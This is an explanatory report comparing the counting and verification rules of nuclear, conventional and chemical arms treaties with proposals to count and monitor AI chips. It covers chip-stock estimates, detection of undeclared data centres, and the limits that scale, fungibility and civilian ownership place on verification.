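# Arms-treaty counting rules applied to AI chips: the limits set by scale and interchangeability

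## What arms treaties counted and how many AI chips there are

Arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, capped each side's missiles, launchers, bombers or warheads. Each side declared how many it had and let the other check. Some researchers have recently proposed that governments limit or monitor advanced artificial intelligence in a similar way, by counting AI chips (also called AI accelerators), which are processors built for the large parallel calculations of AI. They focus on chips because software is easy to copy and leaves few traces, while chips are physical objects made in factories, and inspectors can examine them.

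*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include a register of where chips are, and six would track chips as factories produce them. None of the eight has been implemented. The nearest working examples are the nuclear treaties, which were designed for a few thousand very large objects.

### What the treaties counted

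A counting rule is a treaty provision that sets which items count towards a limit and how many each counts as. A limit of 1,550 warheads means little until the parties have agreed whether a warhead in a storage bunker counts, and whether a parked bomber with nothing on board counts as zero or as everything it could carry. The objects covered by such a rule are called treaty-limited items. The same object can count differently from one treaty to the next. An American B-52 equipped for nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads under a 1991 treaty and as one under a 2010 treaty.

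The first of these agreements was the 1972 Interim Agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, usually called SALT I. It counted launchers, meaning the silos that hold intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and the tubes that hold submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs). It froze land-based launchers at the number each side had built or begun, 1,054 for the United States and about 1,618 for the Soviet Union, and allowed up to 710 American and 950 Soviet submarine tubes. Satellites could count launchers because silos take many months to dig and cannot be moved, and missile submarines come from a handful of shipyards, so neither side had to admit inspectors. But satellite images could not show how many warheads a missile carried. SALT I did not count warheads, and both countries kept adding them.

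START I, signed in 1991, added a limit on warheads without anyone having to count them one by one. From seven years after entry into force, Article II, as printed in the U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty*, allowed each side 1,600 deployed delivery vehicles (missiles with their launchers, plus heavy bombers) and 6,000 attributed warheads. The parties agreed on a number of warheads for each type of missile, and every deployed missile of that type counted as that number, whatever it actually carried. One sub-limit, for example, allowed 154 heavy ICBMs and 1,540 warheads on them, or ten per missile.

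Under START I, a new type of missile counted for the largest number of re-entry vehicles (the cones that bring warheads back through the atmosphere) it had ever carried in a test flight. Simulated releases during a test counted too. The United States could lower the number for its Minuteman III only by destroying the platform that held the warheads and fitting a new one. Up to 150 American bombers with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads each, and up to 180 Soviet ones as eight each. A bomber with other nuclear arms counted as one. The treaty also counted one missile for every deployed launcher, even if a crew had lifted the missile out of its silo and left it at the base.

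This worked because there were few types of missile, and because each side could watch the other's flight tests. The 1991 text lists six American and twelve Soviet types of ballistic missile. An analyst who knew the type and could count the launchers could work out the total with a pencil. (START I also required identifiers on missiles and notices when they moved, and it capped the total payload that each side's missiles could lift.)

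New START, which the American and Russian presidents signed in 2010, limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. For missiles, it replaced attributed warhead numbers with a count of the re-entry vehicles actually in place, which required inspections. These were practical because the treaty confined deployed ICBM launchers to ICBM bases and deployed bombers to air bases, and opened those bases to inspectors. The treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, a convention both sides could accept. Bombers do not normally sit on the runway with nuclear weapons aboard, so counting what they carried would have given a total near zero, while counting what they could carry would have used up much of the limit.

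Both START treaties also specified when a new item began to count, choosing moments that are hard to hide. A missile counted from when it first left the factory, a submarine's tubes from when the submarine was launched, and a bomber from when its airframe first left the assembly building. Under New START, a silo counted once workers had installed and closed its door. Under START I, it counted earlier, from the end of the concrete work or twelve months after digging began, whichever came first, so a silo could not go uncounted for years during construction. The treaties treated a sealed launch canister as containing a missile from the day it left the plant that loaded it, so inspectors did not have to open it.

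Other articles kept the items where inspectors and satellites could find them. New START banned concealment that would obstruct satellite monitoring, limited a spare missile's transit between facilities to 30 days, and prohibited the parties from transferring treaty-limited arms to third countries, except under existing patterns of cooperation.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022), both sides had completed their reductions by 5 February 2018, and in 2021 they agreed to a five-year extension, the longest the treaty allowed. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor in place. The exchange of data had already stopped because Russia had suspended its participation three years earlier.

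### How many AI chips there are

No official world count of AI chips exists, and the best public figures are estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million by the end of 2025. New START allowed its two parties a combined 1,600 launchers and bombers. That is about 12,500 AI chips for each launcher or bomber allowed, based on a chip figure that is now a year old.

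The five are Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. They design chips but mostly have other companies make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. Nvidia accounted for about half of the chips shipped and over 66% of their computing capacity. Google came second with its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), which it uses mainly in its own data centres. Huawei, which US export controls have cut off from TSMC, accounted for about 6% of chips in 2025.

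The 20 million is a running total of shipments, which differs from the current stock. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database does not subtract chips that owners have retired, though Epoch AI argues that this makes little difference because sales have grown so fast that old chips are a small part of the total. The database starts in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the others, and it omits gaming cards and most of the smaller designers. It also includes chips that have reached a customer but are not yet running.

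Chips differ in power far more than the word "chip" suggests, so Epoch AI also states totals in H100-equivalents. The H100 is the Nvidia model that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. To convert, one takes the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second, divides it by the H100's figure, and multiplies by the number of chips:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (chip's peak 8-bit speed ÷ H100's peak 8-bit speed)

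Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. In Epoch AI's data, the older Nvidia A100 counts as a little under a third of an H100, and the H20, which Nvidia weakened for sale in China, counts as about 0.15. The measure is based on chip specifications, and actual performance can differ.

The world total had passed 15 million H100-equivalents when Epoch AI launched its chip sales database in January 2026, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Divided among 20 million chips, that makes the average chip somewhat weaker than an H100.

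Chip counts are easy to confuse with counts of H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten, citing Epoch AI, give a world total of 20.2 million "frontier AI chips" and say that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to an owner. But Epoch AI calculates ownership shares in H100-equivalents, and a total of a little over 15 million at the turn of the year, growing at the rate described below, would have reached about 20 million by spring. So the 20.2 million is probably a quantity of computing power. The difference matters little here because the two counts happened to be close, but it would matter a lot in a treaty with a numerical limit.

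AI chip companies mostly do not publish how many chips they sell, so their sales have to be estimated. For Nvidia, Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts from the revenue that the company reports each quarter for AI computing hardware. It divides that revenue among chip models, using what executives tell investors, and then divides each model's share by an estimated average price. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue to the Hopper generation, which consists of the H100 and its successor, the H200. That revenue implies 4.2 million chips at an average price of $30,000 but 5 million at $25,000, so the estimate depends heavily on the price.

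One good outside check on Epoch AI's model comes from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation up to October 2025, excluding China. The model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. That is decent agreement for a method that infers chip numbers from financial accounts, though the Blackwell figure is about 15% low.

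Chips from the other designers are harder to count. For Google, Epoch AI works from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, and an estimate of what each one costs to make. For Huawei, it relies on outside analysts. For Amazon, it long inferred numbers from the size of known data centres, and in January 2026 it noted in its data that it was relatively confident Amazon had shipped more than 2 million Trainium2 chips. In March, after taking account of figures from Amazon itself, it cut its estimate from about 2.5 million to about 1.4 million, according to its *Changelog* (2026), which lowered the world total by more than a million chips.

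Epoch AI gives 90% intervals for most of its figures, and the top of most intervals is about twice the bottom. Even its more precise estimates are loose by treaty standards. For H100s and H200s shipped in the first quarter of 2024, the January data gave a central figure of about 550,000 and an interval from 467,000 to 647,000, a range of 180,000 chips for one product line in three months.

The total is also growing quickly. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights* series, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 the rate was roughly sixfold. If sales grow 2.5-fold every year, 60% of all the computing power ever sold is less than twelve months old (1 − 1/2.5), and 84% is less than two years old. At that rate, a complete and accurate inventory would cover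 less than half of the computing power that existed a year later.

Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. That was about 65% more chips than in the previous quarter and twice the computing power.

### Where missiles and chips part ways

The most visible difference is that AI chips far outnumber the weapons that arms treaties counted, but a treaty could perhaps still work with enough inspectors and good enough records. The other differences have more to do with the nature of the chips themselves.

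AI chips are interchangeable, or fungible. Any working H100 can do the job of any other, so only their number matters. Missiles of one type are also interchangeable, but a missile is of little use without a launcher that fits it, and START I required that a launcher converted to a new type of missile no longer be able to fire the old one. A count of launchers therefore gave an upper limit on the number of missiles that could be launched. A chip needs a server, electricity and cooling, but ordinary businesses buy all of these, and the same building can house successive generations of chips.

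AI chips also differ from strategic missiles in who owns them. Only governments held the missiles, and two governments could settle the rules for all of them. AI chips belong mainly to companies, and their owners routinely sell them, rent them out and ship them across borders. Epoch AI estimates that five American firms held 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025.

AI chips also go out of use much sooner than missiles. The Minuteman III and the Trident II are listed among the existing American missile types in the START I text of 1991 and again in New START in 2010. For AI chips, Epoch AI assumes a working life of three to six years, and they are used to train frontier models for less time than that. For leading chips from Nvidia's V100 onward, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. If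 a chip treaty had New START's ten-year term, most of the chips on its first list would reach the end of their working lives before it expired.

| Difference | Missiles, launchers and bombers | AI chips | Treaty provisions that leaned on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | At most 800 launchers and bombers per side under New START | Roughly 20 million shipped by the end of 2025 | Inspectors counting individual warheads on a missile |
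| Interchangeability | A missile needs a launcher of its own type | Any chip of a model can replace another, and other models can do the same work at a different speed | One missile assumed in each deployed launcher |
| Ownership and trade | Held by states, with transfers to third countries forbidden | Held mainly by companies, which sell and rent them internationally | Declared bases; the ban on transfers |
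| Service life | Decades | Three to six years | Lists of existing types, each with an agreed number of warheads |

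## Treaties that counted tens of thousands or millions of items

Two agreements of the 1990s show that large numbers alone do not make treaty counting unworkable. One limited tanks, guns and aircraft in Europe, where the parties held almost 200,000 of them. The other required states to destroy millions of chemical weapons. Inspectors under both treaties could do their job without tracking each item throughout its life.

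### Tanks and guns in Europe

Twenty-two states signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) in Paris on 19 November 1990. It set equal limits for NATO and the Warsaw Pact on five kinds of weapon on land between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains, and gave them 40 months from entry into force to meet them. The ceilings below come from the treaty text in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1993). The holdings are those the parties declared, as revised in February 1991 and reported in *Verification of the CFE Treaty* (Koulik and Kokoski, 1991).

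| Weapon | Ceiling for each alliance | NATO holdings | Warsaw Pact holdings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 24,366 | 31,713 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 34,228 | 41,832 |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 | 20,744 | 24,754 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,708 | 8,368 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,594 | 1,662 |

The holdings total about 195,000 weapons, about 120 times the number of launchers and bombers that New START allowed its two parties combined. By the parties' own figures, they had to get rid of about 52,000 weapons, a little over a quarter of the total.

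Under Article III, every weapon of the five kinds inside the zone counted, with a few exceptions such as weapons still in the factory, museum pieces, weapons awaiting export and weapons crossing the zone within seven days. Each counted as one, whatever its age or quality, so NATO planned to pass its newer surplus tanks to members with older ones. Germany, the United States, the Netherlands and Italy were to release more than 2,700 tanks to countries such as Greece and Turkey, which would scrap their own worst equipment in exchange. A limit on the number of chips would give owners the same reason to preserve computing power by scrapping their weakest chips first.

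Agreeing on what to count took more work than the counting rule itself. When NATO and the Warsaw Pact first published their figures, in 1988 and 1989, the totals differed widely, mostly because NATO counted artillery from a calibre of 100 millimetres while the Warsaw Pact started at 75 (and at 50 for mortars). The negotiators settled on 100 partly to make inspection easier. "We couldn't go all over the place looking for every 81mm piece," a Canadian military adviser explained. The negotiators also listed every existing type by name, including 24 types of tank and about 100 of artillery.

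Even so, the parties argued over one Soviet vehicle, the MT-LB, because it could either tow guns or carry infantry. The Soviet Union said that 12,800 of them were tractors and ambulances and did not count. The treaty let an owner take an MT-LB out of the count by removing seats and welding ammunition racks to its side and floor. Chip negotiators would similarly have to decide which chips count. If they set the threshold low enough to include gaming cards, inspectors would have far more places to inspect.

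### Inspecting units and not weapons

Each party reported its weapons by military unit, down to the brigade or regiment, gave each unit's location, and updated the report every December. An inspector visiting a tank regiment could compare the declared number of tanks with the number in the yard, without having to identify individual tanks. Warsaw Pact units had standard equipment tables, so the inspector also knew roughly how many to expect.

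The unit of inspection was the "object of verification", usually a regiment, brigade or air wing, or a storage or repair site that held limited weapons. The parties declared 3,406 of these, which works out at about 57 weapons each. The inspection rules, printed in FAS's *Protocol on Inspection* (FAS is the Federation of American Scientists, which keeps an archive of treaty texts), set each state's quota as a share of its objects:

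- 20% in the first 120 days, to check the opening declarations
- 10% a year during the three years of reductions that followed
- 20% in the 120 days after the reductions
- 15% a year from then on

With 910 declared objects, the Soviet Union would have had to accept 182 inspections in the first four months and about 136 a year in the long run. The long-run total for all parties comes to roughly 510 a year. A regiment with twice as many tanks still required only one visit, and a team could spend up to 48 hours at a declared site.

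NATO had wanted a formula that tied inspection quotas to a country's territory and the number of weapons on it, while the Warsaw Pact preferred to count units, storage sites and training camps. Koulik and Kokoski cite estimates that the NATO version would have produced about 800 inspections a year in the East and 350 in the West. NATO officials reasonably objected that quotas by site would favour states that kept large arsenals in a few places, but the final text was close to the Eastern position.

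The formula had a weakness that showed up at once, because a state that declared fewer objects received fewer inspections. NATO had expected the Soviet Union to declare about 1,600 objects, but the first Soviet list had 895. At 15% a year, that meant about 134 inspections instead of 240. Western experts thought the Soviet Union had counted each large base as one site where NATO would have counted several. Soviet officials said instead that they had merged under-strength units, withdrawn troops from Eastern Europe and cut the number of vehicles at some training grounds to below the reporting threshold. An AI company could likewise declare a group of neighbouring data centres as a single campus to reduce inspections. A chip treaty could prevent this by weighting each site by its computing power, though sites with more computing power would then need longer visits.

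Inspectors could also ask to see undeclared places within areas of up to 65 square kilometres, but the inspected state could refuse. These challenge inspections were limited to 15% of the ordinary quota at first and 23% later, and each one used up an ordinary inspection.

Inspectors tracked weapons individually only when the weapons were due to be destroyed. They could record a tank's serial number, or put their own mark on the tank, and check the number or mark again after its destruction. There was no quota on these inspections, and each state could run at most 20 destruction sites at a time. Some negotiators had proposed tagging the weapons that stayed in service and stationing inspectors at factory gates, but governments adopted neither proposal and accepted that they could not keep track of every weapon.

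They accepted that because small violations did not worry them much. The treaty was meant to make a surprise attack across Europe impossible, and a few hundred extra tanks would not have made one possible. According to Koulik and Kokoski, Western experts were leaning towards treating an excess of 20 to 30% over the limits as militarily significant. This threshold is the violation size, the number of hidden or missing items large enough to matter. For one alliance's tanks, it comes to between 4,000 and 6,000. For 20 million AI chips, the same percentages would give a violation size of 4 to 6 million, at least as many as all the Hopper chips that Nvidia had shipped outside China by October 2025. Few governments would call that insignificant. The violation size chosen for chips determines how many of them inspectors must examine, so it affects the cost of a chip treaty more than the total number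 of chips does.

By May 1996 the parties had reduced their weapons by more than 58,000, according to an account of the treaty's first years kept by FAS.

### The weapons that moved east of the Urals

The treaty's largest gap opened before anyone had signed it. Between January 1989 and November 1990, the Soviet army moved 16,400 tanks, 15,900 armoured vehicles and 25,000 artillery pieces east of the Ural Mountains, according to the *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991). Those 57,300 weapons exceeded the total reductions that all 22 signatories declared. The move broke no rule, because the treaty did not yet exist and its zone ended at the mountains.

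The other parties learned the scale of the transfers on 18 November 1990, the day before the signing, when delegations exchanged data books at the Hofburg Palace in Vienna. According to a history of the treaty reproduced by FAS, American officials put the gap between the Soviet figures and their own estimates at 20,000 to 40,000 items. Soviet diplomats replied that they had announced the transfers in October and that their foreign minister had sent Washington the numbers. Later intelligence lowered the American estimates and closed much of the gap. The dispute was therefore more about weapons that had been legally removed from the count than about false figures.

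A second dispute concerned weapons that stayed in place but changed owner on paper. The Soviet command had reassigned three army divisions to coastal defence, under the navy, and argued that the treaty did not cover naval forces. It made a similar claim about armoured vehicles held by the strategic rocket forces. NATO disagreed, and several governments, including that of the United States, suspended ratification.

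The settlement came in June 1991 in two statements. In a legally binding one, the Soviet Union agreed to cut its holdings by a further 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces, the numbers its coastal and naval infantry units held. It also accepted that land-based weapons in the zone would count "irrespective of assignment" unless an agreed exception applied. The other statement was a political promise to destroy or convert 6,000 tanks, 1,500 armoured vehicles and 7,000 artillery pieces beyond the Urals by the end of 1995.

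Nobody had the right to inspect that second set of reductions. FAS's *Destruction Commitments East of the Urals* notes that Moscow promised only "sufficient visible evidence", which in practice meant evidence that satellites could pick up. Six weeks before the deadline, a Russian general announced that Russia could not afford to finish. The Jamestown Foundation reported the progress he gave as 1,141 tanks, 608 armoured vehicles and 2,709 artillery pieces. In 1996 the parties accepted a new deadline of 2000, and Russia agreed to leave hatches and engine covers open on tanks left out in the weather and to let foreign experts look at them before scrapping. Russia missed the new deadline for tanks as well, and destroyed the 6,000th in June 2003, twelve years after the promise, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Finishes Destroying Tanks* (2003).

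The period between the first serious talks and the first declaration would be more dangerous for chips than it was for tanks. Moving 57,300 heavy weapons took the Soviet railways most of two years and was visible from space. Chips can leave by air freight, and a company can legally sell them to a buyer in a country outside the agreement. Koulik and Kokoski note that the parties could have negotiated a ban on such weapons transfers separately from the treaty. A chip agreement could go further and count holdings as of a date before the talks began, so that parties would at least have to explain any missing chips. The Soviet concession on reassigned units would apply almost unchanged, and a chip in the territory would count whichever ministry, contractor or cloud customer uses it.

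### Destroying the chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the simpler aim of banning the weapons altogether, so inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) have to watch declared stocks fall to zero. When the last American munition was destroyed in Kentucky on 7 July 2023, OPCW (2023) put the total it had verified as destroyed at 72,304.34 tonnes of chemical agent. Eight states had declared those stocks, according to India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention (2024). The usual figure for the munitions and containers that held the agent is about 8.67 million.

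Each state with chemical weapons had to declare every storage site and its contents, listing the chemicals and the type and number of munitions. Inspectors checked the stores against the declaration, then had access to the destruction plants while the plants were operating. They could therefore count munitions as they were destroyed, without tracking individual shells through decades of storage. Because the convention also bans production, stocks could not legally be replenished, and each year's verified destruction permanently reduced what remained. OPCW (2024) reports that by 2023 only 358 tonnes were left to destroy.

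This let a small staff handle a very large number of items. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) puts the OPCW's present force at about 100 inspectors. The process was slow, though. The convention's original deadline was 2007, and it allowed extensions only to 2012.

The result also covers only what states chose to declare. Some are believed to keep secret reserves, as the Inquirer's *US destroys its last chemical weapons, watchdog hails milestone* (2023) noted at the time, and the OPCW's own director-general spoke that day of recent uses of toxic chemicals as weapons. An exact count at the plant gate cannot reveal a shell that never arrives there. (For factories that make chemicals with peaceful uses, the convention relies on reports and inspections of industry, including reports of trade.)

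### Which of these conditions hold for chips

Many AI chips sit together in large numbers, as tanks did in regiments and shells in depots. If the 20 million chips shipped by the end of 2025 were spread over as many places as the CFE parties declared, each place would hold about 5,900, and the biggest AI data centres hold many times that. Operators also install chips in rows of identical racks, which gives an inspector something like a regiment's standard equipment table. These features make chips easier to count at large sites, but they help less with small server rooms, rented racks and warehouses. Epoch AI could not trace an owner for roughly a fifth of the world's AI computing power.

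What helped the chemical weapons inspectors most was a stock that could only shrink, but the stock of AI chips is growing. The CFE treaty is a less clear contrast, because it didn't limit production, and states could add new tanks as long as they stayed under their ceilings. But they were cutting their forces overall, so an annual report was enough. Chip sales are growing so fast that an annual report would be badly out of date before the next one came in. Inspectors would have to count new chips as they are made, which the CFE parties chose not to do for tanks.

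There is a precedent for monitoring weapons as they leave the factory. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Andersson Sundén and colleagues write, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. They had one factory to watch, whereas tanks came from factories in many countries. AI chips come close to the single-factory case because a count at TSMC's plants could catch most new chips, though Huawei's supply would need separate arrangements.

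Chips could be destroyed at a few plants in front of inspectors, but at present they are not, and no rule requires owners to take old chips to any particular place. A treaty could name the sites, as the CFE parties did, and inspectors could check serial numbers on arrival. Verification would be harder than for tanks in one respect, because a tank cut in half is visibly destroyed while a dead chip looks the same as a working one. Inspectors would have to test the chips or see them crushed.

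The comparison with chips is weakest on state ownership. Armies owned the tanks and governments owned the shells, and with few exceptions nobody else wanted them. The CFE treaty did allow each state to convert a limited number of tanks, usually no more than 750, into bulldozers, fire engines and the like. Chips, however, are used mainly for civilian purposes. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that sarin has no civilian use, while the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. A bare count is attractive because inspectors don't have to judge how chips are used, but it sends them into thousands of ordinary businesses that have done nothing unusual. The same group points out that the chemical convention's 1997 inspection procedures still largely work, whereas AI capabilities change on a cycle of 6 to 24 months.

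Politics may matter more than any of this. Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, scored the verification rules of 31 arms control agreements, using weights they chose themselves for factors such as the depth of inspectors' access. START I, New START and the 1987 missile treaty scored highest, and agreements among many states generally scored lower, even for equally dangerous weapons. They attribute this to two rivals having the same incentive to demand checks and the same ability to carry them out. The United States and China might be such a pair for chips, but chips are also owned, rented and made in other countries. Most of the evidence that large counts can work also comes from one unusual decade. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, found 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and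 none in the 2000s. Russia formally left the CFE treaty in November 2023 (The Atlas News, *Russian Federation Formally Withdraws From Treaty on Conventional Forces in Europe*, 2023), four months after the last declared chemical munition was destroyed.

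## Finding the chips that already exist

Every treaty count starts from a first declaration, in which each party states its existing holdings when the agreement takes effect. Inspectors then add what the factories deliver, subtract what the parties destroy, and compare the result with what they find on site. If a state leaves an item off its first declaration, the totals still match every year afterwards, because the item is never counted.

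Under New START, each side provided its first full set of data within 45 days of entry into force. START I also let inspectors visit the listed bases in the treaty's first months to check the figures. Inspectors could not find unlisted bases by visiting listed ones, so the two governments relied on satellites for that. Each had photographed the other's silo fields and submarine yards for years before signing any treaty, and heavy bombers stood in the open beside long runways. Each government could therefore compile its own list of the other's launchers and compare it with the official one, so a state that left out a silo would have gained very little and risked the whole treaty. Missiles on trucks and trains were harder to track, and START I confined them to small declared areas.

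Nobody has such a second list for chips. There is no first list either, because the companies that own most of the chips don't publish an inventory. Owners would declare their chips to their own government, which would then declare them to the other parties, and someone could falsify the declaration at either step. Koopmanschap and Barten include the search for undeclared chips in their taxonomy but leave aside how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

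### Telling military from civilian use

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, August 2026) looks for lessons for AI in the history of arms control. It draws on a framework by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who use two variables to explain why states manage to limit some technologies and not others. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. Integration is how far the technology has spread through the armed forces and the civilian economy. Inspectors need to see more when distinguishability is low, and inspections reveal more when integration is high, because the technology sits next to many other things the inspected country would like to keep private.

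Long-range missiles are now easy to tell apart from space rockets, but they were not always. When the United States proposed a freeze on missiles in 1964, Soviet space rockets and military missiles shared boosters and launch sites. Washington asked to inspect both kinds of site, Moscow refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the military missiles sat in silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from a few well-known centres. American negotiators stopped demanding inspections, which cleared the way for the first launcher limits. Missiles also had few other uses, so a visit to a missile base revealed little about the rest of the country.

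AI chips do badly on both variables. An H100 can switch from running an advertising system to running a military planning tool with no visible change. Chips like it are also used in search engines, cloud services, research laboratories and government agencies. Vaynman and Volpe expect agreements to fail for technologies that do badly on both variables. They include drones, cyber weapons and recent space technology in this group, and think military AI will join it.

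That verdict applies less strongly to chips for two reasons. First, Vaynman and Volpe sorted whole weapons and weapon platforms and left out components such as microprocessors, so their prediction is about AI systems, not the hardware. Second, inspectors who only count chips don't have to judge what the chips do, which avoids the problem of distinguishability but not that of integration. Daley places large computing clusters between missiles and biotechnology because they are big industrial installations that use a lot of power, but a single cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research and intelligence work at once.

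### Hidden capacity fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any group of chips large enough to break an agreement has to be under control. They divide the work into three problems: preventing escape, where monitored sites break the rules; preventing uncontrolled acquisition, where new chips go to unmonitored sites; and detecting hidden capacity, the existing chips that nobody declared. Most existing chips would come under control through declarations, so the search would only need to find the rest.

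They then ask how well the measures for each problem hold up as the computing power needed for a violation falls. They call the point at which a measure stops working its enforcement breaking point. Measures to prevent escape hold up fairly well, because inspectors watch each chip in a monitored building and can, in the worst case, cut the building's power. Measures to prevent acquisition also hold up, because few companies make the chips. Measures to detect hidden capacity fail first, and two of the eight proposals they compare include none.

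The reason is mostly cooling. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and a large site needs outdoor machinery to remove it. The table gives the figures that Koopmanschap and Barten assembled for three sizes of site.

| Size of site | Power draw | Cooling equipment visible outside | Where else it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | About 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers beside a building of about 2,000 square metres | Mostly on much larger buildings |
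| 1,000 H100-equivalents | About 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 H100-equivalents | About 100 kilowatts | Outdoor condensers beside a 12-metre container | Similar units on 43% of US commercial buildings |

So satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts and may fail below that. The evidence for this threshold is limited, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. It comes from one analysis by Joshua Clymer, who tested a classifier on satellite images. The classifier detected every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones in the sample. Intelligence agencies with better images may do better.

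Electricity records can help find data centres, but a constant 10-megawatt load could also be a smelter, a paper mill or one of 137 known cryptocurrency mines in the United States. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above a tenth of a megawatt. Operators who generate their power on site don't appear in the utility's records. The heavy data traffic of a training run stays inside the building, so outside eavesdroppers cannot intercept it. Vibration sensors have to be close to a data centre, so they can only confirm sites that are already suspected.

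All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if someone is, even hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out.

Whether a blind spot below 10,000 H100s matters depends on where the treaty sets its limit. Koopmanschap and Barten list the thresholds in each proposal. Several are in operations per second, which can be converted to H100s using the chip's rated 8-bit speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵. Anthony Aguirre's proposal would prohibit clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 50,000 H100s, and require licences above about 500. Andrea Miotti and colleagues would prohibit clusters above 10¹⁹, or about 5,000 H100s, and require licences above about 50. Aaron Scher and colleagues would monitor any group of more than 16 H100s. Only the 50,000 limit is in the range where satellites work well.

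Scher and colleagues would also ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations. At full rated speed, 100 H100s in a shipping container would reach that number in about two months. In practice, chips run well below their rated speed during training, so half a year is more realistic, but that still gives inspectors little time to find one container.

### Known owners and unknown addresses

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to estimate how many chips could be hidden today. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips (probably H100-equivalents) to an owning company. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belonged to Chinese owners that it did not list separately, and 3.36 million to smaller companies or unknown owners. Only 15% of the 20.2 million were in data centres that Epoch AI had identified. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could also trace much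 of the 4.5 million, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides estimated sales among buyers, without tracing any chips to buildings. Nvidia tells investors that roughly half of its data-centre revenue comes from a handful of the largest cloud companies, and Epoch AI splits that half using analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending. For 2025 it gave Amazon and Google about 9% each, but it cautions that the split between the two may have changed. Chips smuggled to China are presumably counted under whoever bought them first. Epoch AI's median estimate in *Diversion and resale* (2026) is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled there through 2025.

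The ceiling of a million also assumes that companies with known holdings hide nothing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (April 2026) put Google's TPUs at almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a confidence interval from 3.1 to 4.5 million. A company with similar holdings could leave half a million H100-equivalents off its declaration, enough to fill fifty sites of 10,000 each, and the declared figure would still fall inside the interval. Outside estimates can therefore expose an absurd declaration, but not one that is 10% too low.

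More is known about where the chips are, and the 15% figure is already out of date. Epoch AI estimated that its database of AI data centres covered 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. In September it covered 44%, at 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

Its researchers learn of sites from news reports, company announcements, social media posts and other databases, then study permits and satellite images. In the images, cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers searched images of the county and found large buildings on freshly cleared land. The buildings matched those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. This worked,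 but Amazon was not hiding the buildings. Most of the sites are in the United States, where local governments often put permits online.

The other 54% is not all hidden either, since Epoch AI mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024 and prioritises the biggest. It warns that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount. A treaty that obliged owners to list their sites would close much of this gap quickly. A bigger worry for inspectors is Epoch AI's finding that Amazon's standard data centre can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips with no obvious cooling fans outside. Koopmanschap and Barten's 10-megawatt threshold depends on visible cooling, so it may miss some fairly large sites. Epoch AI expects Amazon's design to become less practical as chips use more power.

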